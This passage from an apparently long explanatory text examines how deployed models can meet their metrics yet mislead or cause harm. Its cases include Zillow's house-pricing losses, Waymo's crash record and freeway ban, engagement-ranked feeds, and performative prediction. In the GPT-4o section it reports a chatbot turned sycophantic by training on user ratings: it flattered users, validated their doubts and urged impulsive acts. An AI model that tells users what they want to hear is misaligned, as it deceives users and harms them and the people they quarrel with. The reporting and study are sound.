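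Both measures depend on rare losses, and test data may contain none. Model A makes a $50,000 error once in 2,000 decisions, so a test set of 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing no such error. The team would then typically estimate Model A's expected loss at about $0.95 and prefer it to Model B. If the test set contained one $50,000 error, the estimate would be about $51, nearly twice the true figure. The team would need about 6,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these errors, and about 200,000 to estimate their frequency to within 20%.

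If a severe error never occurs in n independent test cases, its true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 cases without a severe error, the rate could be as high as 0.3%, which at $50,000 per error is an expected loss of up to $150 per decision. This rule does not estimate how much a severe error would cost. The most expensive possible error may never have happened, so a team has to estimate its cost from knowledge of the business.

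### Which cases the errors fall on

An average can also hide a group of cases in which the model works badly. In *Structured Error Analysis*, Priyank Jain, a data scientist at the mobile operator Boost Mobile, writes that a model that detects faults in telecoms equipment with 94% accuracy nationally could be 97% accurate at dense urban sites but 61% accurate at rural ones. Those figures imply that only about one site in twelve is rural, yet rural sites account for more than half of the errors.

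Jain recommends that teams build a test set to cover every type of equipment and site, keep the result for each case, and recalculate performance within each group. The team then looks for clusters of similar errors and decides whether to fix each cluster, accept and document it, or stop using the model for those cases. Jain offers no data on how often this prevents failures, but the calculation takes little work for a team that already stores its test results.

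Splitting an average into groups soon leaves some too small for reliable results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, had this problem when it compared Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. These city figures are less reliable than the overall one because the whole study included only 64 crashes in driverless operation, and Waymo had begun limited service in Austin only in 2024.

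Suppose driverless cars have three crashes in a city, and human drivers would also have had three over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for the driverless cars' crash rate runs from 79% below the human rate to 192% above it, so the result is compatible with both excellent and dangerous driving.

Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. If a model works equally well for 20 groups and a team tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look significantly different by luck. A team can collect extra cases from small groups or combine several months of data, and it should treat a wide interval as too little evidence to conclude that the model works well for a group. If it finds a real gap between groups of people, it still has to decide which error rates to equalise, because common fairness criteria can conflict.

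How subgroups compare also depends on which outcome is measured. San Francisco had the second-worst result in the IIHS study, but in Waymo's own later data on injury crashes it has the largest improvement over human drivers of any city. The data also cover different periods, so the two rankings could both be correct. A subgroup check also covers only the groups somebody thought to define, so a team that compared only cities would not learn how its cars behave at roadworks.

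### When errors happen together

A company's total loss depends on whether its errors cancel out. Suppose it buys 1,000 houses using price estimates that are right on average, with a standard deviation of $30,000. The variance of the total error is:

variance of total = n × σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of houses, σ is the standard deviation for one house and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two houses. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the total has a standard deviation of about $0.95 million. If ρ is 0.25, perhaps because every estimate relies on the same housing market forecast, the standard deviation is about $15 million.

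Accuracy on individual houses is the same in both cases, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them. Buying more houses reduces only the independent part of the average error. At a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average error per house stays above $15,000 however many houses the company buys.

### How Zillow's forecasts became purchases

Zillow Offers, the house-buying business whose collapse Hall and colleagues described, had shared errors, and its overestimates could also do more harm than its underestimates. Zillow made an owner a quick cash offer, renovated the house and resold it. Because that took time, its algorithm had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, according to *Price Prediction Turns Perilous*. When a forecast was too low, Zillow usually lost only a possible deal, since the owner could refuse, but a forecast that was too high could leave it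 with a house it had paid too much for.

Economists call this adverse selection. In an article from Stanford's business school, the economist Amit Seru explains that companies of this kind value houses too quickly to see their quality. An average price will seem too low to someone with an unusually good house, but it will please someone whose house has hidden flaws.

Suppose the company's estimates are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of $20,000, and it offers exactly what it estimates. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that, the company buys half of the houses it bids on and overpays by an average of about $16,000. Cutting every offer by $15,000 only reduces the average overpayment to about $11,600, because owners whose offers are now below their houses' value refuse to sell. The company then buys 23% of the houses. If the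 market becomes harder to predict and the standard deviation doubles, the average overpayment without the cut doubles to about $32,000, although the estimates are still right on average.

Real owners also value speed and convenience, so some accept less than their house would fetch, which is how such a business can make money. But a test on all the houses sold in a city would not measure the error on the houses that owners chose to sell to Zillow. This selection effect resembles that of picking the top scorer among many models, except that the sellers make the choice.

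Stock dealers face the same problem in a milder form. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* points out that they trade a limited number of different shares and can respond when unusually many people want to sell one of them. A company buying thousands of different houses gets a much weaker warning.

Nobody has shown how much of Zillow's loss came from adverse selection. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a teaching case from the University of Virginia's business school, presents adverse selection as "one possible reason" for the failure.

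Zillow wrote down its houses by about $304 million in the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive (Zillow, 2021). It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it was still buying. Zillow had already stopped making new offers, but switching off the pricing system could not cancel the purchases it was contracted to complete. The division that bought and sold houses lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, while Zillow's advertising and listings business earned $130 million.

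Zillow bought 9,680 houses in those three months and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The write-down came to about $31,000 for each house it bought. Bank of America analysed more than 300 houses that Zillow had listed for sale and found that the company had vastly overpaid in some cities (Kahn, 2021). A national average would have partly hidden the overpayment in those cities.

### Was the model or the management to blame?

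Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting, saying the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, supported that view in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, saying "COVID broke our models". On this account, the market changed in a way that past data could not have predicted.

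Critics found this too generous. Zillow failed in a market where prices were rising fast, which should have made up for many of its mistakes, and Sacramento Appraisal Blog (2021) argued that the company had simply overpaid. Fortune (2022) reported that Zillow had sped up its buying after a record quarterly profit of $52 million. Profit in a rising market is poor evidence of skill at pricing, because price gains can cover overpayments on individual houses.

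Zillow also ran short of capacity to renovate and resell houses. It blamed this for quarterly revenue of $1.2 billion in its housing division, against a forecast of about $1.45 billion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Zillow first cited a labour shortage when it stopped making offers in October, and the extent of its overpaying became clear only later. The backlog made the forecasting problem worse, because Zillow had to predict prices further ahead for houses that waited longer for a builder.

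The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The model's error roughly determined how much Zillow lost on each house, and management determined how many houses it bought. If Zillow had bought only as many houses as it sold that quarter, with the same average write-down, it would have written off about $95 million instead of $304 million. This estimate is rough because Zillow might have bid more carefully if it had been buying fewer houses. But it suggests that limiting purchases could have prevented most of the loss without more accurate forecasts.

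Zillow's management could have calculated its exposure to falling prices without knowing which forecasts were wrong. By early November, Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for roughly $2.8 billion. A further 5% fall in prices would have cost it about $140 million on those houses alone. Zillow eventually reached a similar conclusion about the whole business. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes its statement that reaching the necessary scale would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile, for a much lower return than it had imagined.

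### What Waymo's crash record covers

Waymo has much stronger evidence that its system is good on average. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The IIHS study found an 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million miles, although it relied on Waymo for the mileage.

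On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In response to the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every city but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

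This was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it told federal regulators of more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The department based its order on what it called "recurring incursions" despite those corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

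The 82% figure compares Waymo with human drivers only on surface streets, so it does not address the department's concern. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human benchmark and says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It also has too few miles for a reliable result on fatal crashes. By the rule above, even a fleet that drove 271 million miles without a fatal crash could have a true rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

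The average also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes firm conclusions difficult, because today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. In response to this kind of criticism, Waymo says that most of the miles are recent, and that splitting the data by version would leave too little for each one. It uses a separate safety review to decide whether a new version is ready.

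The crash rate does not count cars that enter a closure and hit nobody, so it misses the fault behind these incursions. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared cause. Cars running the same software may all repeat one mistake, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with a fault that returned after a recall.

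Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, but that is weak evidence about how dangerous such incursions are. If one incursion in 100 injured a road worker, there would still be an 89% chance that 12 incursions injured nobody.

The incidents gave the department evidence of a repeated hazard, but they do not show that Waymo's cars cause harm at a higher overall rate than human drivers on freeways. To show that, the department would need to know how many freeway miles the cars drove for each incursion, how often human drivers enter closures, and how the two compare on ordinary freeway crashes.

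### Can a restriction cost lives?

If a system is safer than what it replaces, restricting it can cause the harm the restriction is meant to prevent. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles on surface streets than average human drivers. If passengers travelled five million of those miles with average human drivers instead, there would be about one more serious crash. When its cars were driving just over four million miles a week, Waymo similarly estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days.

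Waymo also cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, objected in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. The victims of crashes that a restriction fails to prevent are also harder to identify than a worker hit by a driverless car, so a regulator may give them too little weight.

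This argument is strong against a total ban on Waymo, but California let its cars stay on surface streets, where the evidence supports them. Whether the freeway ban reduces serious crashes depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose human drivers have 0.10 serious crashes per million freeway miles and Waymo's cars have 0.02 away from roadworks. The ban would then reduce serious crashes only if roadworks added more than 0.08 per million miles, or one every 12.5 million miles. Waymo would have to drive tens of millions of freeway miles to find out whether they do.

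The calculation also depends on what passengers do instead. Some will take a slower Waymo ride on surface streets, and others will ride with a taxi or ride-hailing driver. Waymo's benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones, and the company says no public data allows the same comparison with ride-hailing drivers. If those drivers are safer than average, the ban causes fewer deaths than Waymo's figures imply.

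## How can a system that meets its targets harm the people it affects?

A company's metrics mostly record what its users do, usually soon after they do it. A system can therefore meet its targets while giving users something they like that is bad for them, or while harming people who never use it. For example, Waymo's passengers can rate their ride, but workers at a freeway closure can't rate a car that drives in among them. A system can also change the data that the company later uses to judge and retrain it, so the figures look good while outcomes get worse.

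### A chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

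The cause lay in ChatGPT's training, which partly uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the chatbot's memory and to the freshness of its data may also have contributed, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

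Offline evaluations of OpenAI's new model generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published model guidelines discouraged it. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, but the test was a weak check on the training because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become a reward signal in training.

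OpenAI also asks expert testers to talk to each new model to get a feel for it. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style. The numbers were favourable, and the company launched the model despite these impressions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

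For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to this version every day, when return rates had become an important measure for the company. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy, which suggests a clearer warning than OpenAI described. The rollback didn't remove the problem. It restored a version from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

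In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but the testers' objection that something was "slightly off" was vague. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

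### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it also committed to testing for sycophancy before launches, giving hands-on testing more weight and trying some updates on volunteers first. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI would also announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

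By August 2025, OpenAI was training its models to be less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B tests are better evidence because a fixed test can resemble the training too closely, but both results depend on how OpenAI defines and scores sycophancy.

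The company then added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot and for its handling of delusions, psychosis and mania. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers rises from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on mental health between the August and October versions. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores don't describe ordinary conversations, and the gains may partly reflect fixes for those kinds of case. In Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, an OpenAI research lead lists work on sycophancy among the improvements in a May 2026 update to the default model.

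OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 to the one it had faced in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of answers from its new GPT-5.6 Sol model complied with the company's policies, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it was replacing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The company released the model and undertook to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. This decision has better support than the earlier one because the online experiments measured harmful answers as well as user satisfaction.

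An experiment can easily miss a rare harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users in each group would include about seven such people per group. If a new version doubled that number to 14, the difference could still be due to chance, but a modest rise in thumbs-up ratings would be obvious.

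The latest documents extend the concern about dependence to everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and reports better scores than GPT-5.6 Sol's on emotional reliance in tests for under-18s. Together these documents are good evidence that OpenAI now measures what it failed to measure in April 2025, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back a model its users liked. That decision depends on who has the authority to block a launch.

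### Harm to people who never use the system

A flattering chatbot can also harm the person its user has quarrelled with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

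Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. One possible reason for the effect is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

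The experiment measured intentions immediately after a conversation about a fairly minor conflict, and nobody asked the other person what happened next. It also compared two chatbots without a control group that used no chatbot, so the sycophantic version may have made people less willing to apologise, or the other version may have made them more willing. In either case, a company that chose between the two by user ratings would pick the one that was worse for the other person.

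An A/B test can miss harm to people outside the experiment, even when it runs for a long time on many users. Suppose a navigation app sends 1,000 drivers a day down a residential street, saving each driver two minutes. The experiment records 2,000 minutes saved a day but not the noise and danger for residents, who are in neither the treatment group nor the control group.

### What ranking by engagement selects

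A hostile social media post can harm both the person who reads it, by upsetting them, and the people it attacks, by turning the reader against them. Most platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to react to a post or spend time on it. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it.

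In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited this algorithm with 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. Comparing each user's two sets separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the user's choice of whom to follow.

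The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Authors' hostility to the reader's political opponents or other out-groups | +0.24 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
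| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was even larger, at 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. A team that looked only at time spent would therefore have considered the algorithm a success, although users said they preferred the tweets they would have seen in date order to its political selections.

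Ranking by what users say they want helps reduce content that they dislike, but does much less for the people whom they enjoy seeing attacked. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of ranking by scoring each of a participant's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then keeping the top ten. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's selection, and it included fewer tweets from the reader's opponents.

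When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that readers wanted equally by favouring the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced the hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. Ranking by stated wishes may also work better on a real platform, which has far more tweets to choose from than the 20 in the audit. The engagement algorithm had already picked about half of those 20.

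### Do hostile feeds change people?

The audit measured reactions to individual tweets, which may fade quickly. Field experiments on lasting attitudes have found much less. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation (recounted in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*).

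In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Neither feed significantly changed users' wellbeing or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. However, people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

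The evidence for the shift in opinion comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment, and they may differ from other users. People can also disagree about whether a change in political opinion is a harm. But the effect is substantial, and no engagement metric would measure it.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested feeds that might do better. They used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one added news from a range of reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, including narrowing the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They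 had no detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The fall in polarisation met the usual 5% standard for significance, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and the chance of at least one such result by luck among ten is roughly 40%. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts down and found a similar fall of 2.1 points, which makes the finding more believable.

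The evidence that engagement ranking selects angrier posts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes individual users more hostile over several months. Small or null results don't settle how the ranking affects society, because these experiments changed the feeds of only a few users. Suppose a platform gives some users a new ranking that favours angry posts. Writers notice what succeeds and write more angry posts, which also reach users on the old ranking. The share of angry posts rises from 10% to 14% in feeds with the new ranking and from 10% to 13% in feeds with the old one. Comparing the two groups shows a difference of only one percentage point, although the new ranking has raised the share by four points in one group and three in the other.

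### When a model changes the data it learns from

A ranking's feedback loop includes writers who adapt to it and readers who change whom they follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved to X's algorithmic feed began to follow more of the conservative activists it promoted. Their chronological feeds, which show only accounts they follow, then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched. This may explain why switching the algorithm off changed so little, since people still followed accounts it had promoted. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline, and Milli and colleagues, who used one in their audit, may have underestimated the algorithm's long-run effect.

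Performative prediction is the general term for predictions that change the data they are meant to describe. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and colleagues with putting the idea into mathematical form in 2020. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once the company deploys it. A model's performative risk, a term that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains, is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

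performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model that was best on the old data may no longer be best on D(θ). The company itself causes this distribution shift. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against equating it with Goodhart's law. A prediction can change the data simply because people act on it as intended, even if nobody tries to raise a score.

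Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The hospital treats all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, so 20 patients deteriorate. The treatment's success therefore lowers the model's measured precision from 40% on old records to 20% on live outcomes, even though the model identifies patients at risk as well as it did before.

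An engineer could easily mistake this for concept drift and retrain the model. In the new data, 20% of patients like these deteriorate, so the new model predicts a risk of 20%. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk of at least 30%, it will stop treating them, and 40 of the next 100 will deteriorate. Retraining on those outcomes raises the prediction to 40% again, and treatment resumes. The predictions are wrong in every round, and in every second round the hospital fails to prevent 20 deteriorations per 100 patients that treatment would have prevented.

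Retraining doesn't always cycle through the same models. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that an optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's, but a stable model need not be optimal. In the hospital example, the result of repeated retraining depends on the threshold for treatment.

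| Hospital treats patients with a predicted risk of at least | Prediction after repeated retraining | Deteriorations per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Stays at 20% | 20 |
| 30% | Alternates between 20% and 40% | Alternates between 40 and 20 |
| 50% | Stays at 40% | 40 |

With the 50% threshold, the predictions are accurate and retraining changes nothing, but 20 more patients deteriorate than with the 15% threshold. The hospital therefore can't conclude that it is treating the right patients just because the model is accurate and stable.

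The hospital needs to know each patient's risk without treatment. Its old records contain that information but gradually go out of date, and its new records lack it for every patient who was treated. The hospital could get this information by randomly withholding the treatment from some patients, but that is hard to justify when the treatment works. It can at least record whom it treated, so that engineers don't count a prevented deterioration as a false alarm.

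A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it predicts are likely to default, which increases their risk of defaulting. Suppose that 2% of a group of borrowers default at 8% interest and 4% default at 15%, and that the lender charges the higher rate if the predicted risk is above 3%. A model that predicts 4% leads to the higher rate and 4% of the borrowers default, while a model that predicts 2% leads to the lower rate and 2% default. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and retraining either on the resulting data would not change its prediction. A lender that began with the model predicting 4% would see its predictions confirmed and have no reason to suspect that it had doubled the number of defaults.

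The model that predicts 2% has the lower performative risk. Its average squared error is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, against 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 for the other. But a low prediction error doesn't guarantee a good outcome for borrowers. If a third, extremely high rate made 99% of them default, a model that predicted 99% would have an error of only 0.0099, because the outcome would be almost certain.

### Which harms would reach the business metric?

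Some of these harms eventually show up in a company's own results. If flattery merely annoys people, they will come to use the chatbot less, and a longer experiment or a good surrogate metric could detect the harm. With GPT-4o, user complaints exposed the problem within two days, well before it could have affected long-run retention figures.

Dependence may raise the business metric. In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way the people doing worst would look like the most loyal customers. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what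 they came to do. It still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end.

Harm to third parties usually reaches a company only through courts, regulators or the press. A person who never receives an apology, for example, has no account to cancel and probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. Severe harm to users can also reach the company this way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. These cases reached the company as legal claims and news reports while ChatGPT's usage was growing,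 though they don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

Alternative social media feeds seem to affect use differently on different platforms. Those that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A company that judged the feeds by time spent might therefore have adopted them on X and rejected them on Facebook and Reddit, without considering whether they affected polarisation.

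The lender in the example would probably never discover its mistake from its profits. Suppose it makes 100 one-year loans of €1,000 and loses the whole amount on each default. At the lower rate, two borrowers default and it earns 98 × €80 − 2 × €1,000 = €5,840. At the higher rate, four default and it earns 96 × €150 − 4 × €1,000 = €10,400. The prediction that doubles defaults therefore also raises the lender's profit, unless a competitor offers these borrowers a better rate.

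The hospital would notice the effect of withdrawing treatment if it paid for the longer stays that followed. But managers who judged the model only by precision might switch it off while it was preventing 20 deteriorations in every 100 patients it flagged.

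## Can the missing concerns be added as more metrics?

After withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI began to score new models for sycophancy, a harm it had previously failed to measure. A defender of metrics can argue from this example that when a system does harm that its metric misses, the company should measure that harm as well and include it in the optimisation.

As with the errors of a fraud model, the company can either set a limit on each harm or give each harm a price:

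with limits: maximise M, subject to H₁ ≤ L₁, H₂ ≤ L₂ and so on

with weights: maximise M − w₁H₁ − w₂H₂ and so on

M is the main metric, and each H is a measured harm. For each harm, L is the maximum amount the company will accept, and w is how much of M the company would give up to avoid one unit of that harm.

Suppose an online shop has three versions of a recommendation model. Let w be the rise in sales, in percentage points, that the shop would give up to avoid a 1% rise in complaints.

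| Version | Sales | Complaints | Score if w = 0.05 | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3% | +20% | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | +2% | +4% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| C | +1% | −5% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Each version wins at one of the three prices, so the result depends on which price the shop chooses. If the shop instead limits extra complaints to 5%, it can rule out A and pick B for its higher sales without having to price a complaint. But the same limit would exclude a version that raised sales by 10% and complaints by 5.1%, even though the shop might well prefer that version to B.

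In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Jiang and colleagues favour limits over weights, based mostly on experience at Google. A requirement that a model find 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing however many other requirements the company sets, whereas weights can interact in unexpected ways. They show that limits can express many goals, including a minimum accuracy for a particular group and a maximum share of decisions a new model may change.

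YouTube's live recommendation system sets minimum levels for some metrics. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system shows random pairs of videos in a small fraction of requests and uses the responses to estimate how different ranking formulas would affect those metrics. The system then makes the smallest adjustment that keeps them all above their minimums, and repeats the process regularly. In one live test, the researchers deliberately used a model that lowered one of these metrics. The metric fell by 13.4% with a fixed formula and by 2.25% with the automatically adjusted one, which was still almost three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes.

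### How a company tests a limit

Companies also apply limits when they decide whether to launch a change. A guardrail metric must not worsen beyond a set limit while the company improves another metric. For example, a team at Spotify that wants people to play more music might use the time they spend on podcasts as a guardrail.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out Spotify's rules. The team first chooses a margin, the largest fall it would tolerate. A non-inferiority test then compares two hypotheses about the true effect, δ:

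null hypothesis: δ ≤ −margin

alternative: δ > −margin

The test assumes an unacceptable fall until the data rule it out, so a team with too little data fails. Spotify recommends launching only if at least one target metric has significantly improved, no metric has significantly worsened, every guardrail has passed this test, and the experiment shows no sign of a fault.

Many changes, such as moving to new software, aim only to leave users' experience as it was. According to *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), most companies' experiment platforms use an easier rule for these changes and approve them if the confidence interval for the effect contains zero. The invented results below show how this rule can go wrong when the company would tolerate a fall of 0.5%.

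| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change | −1% | −0.03% |
| 95% confidence interval | −4.9% to +2.9% | −0.05% to −0.01% |
| Rule that the interval must contain zero | Launch | Block |
| Non-inferiority test with a 0.5% margin | Fail | Pass |
| Expected loss | 1.4% | 0.03% |

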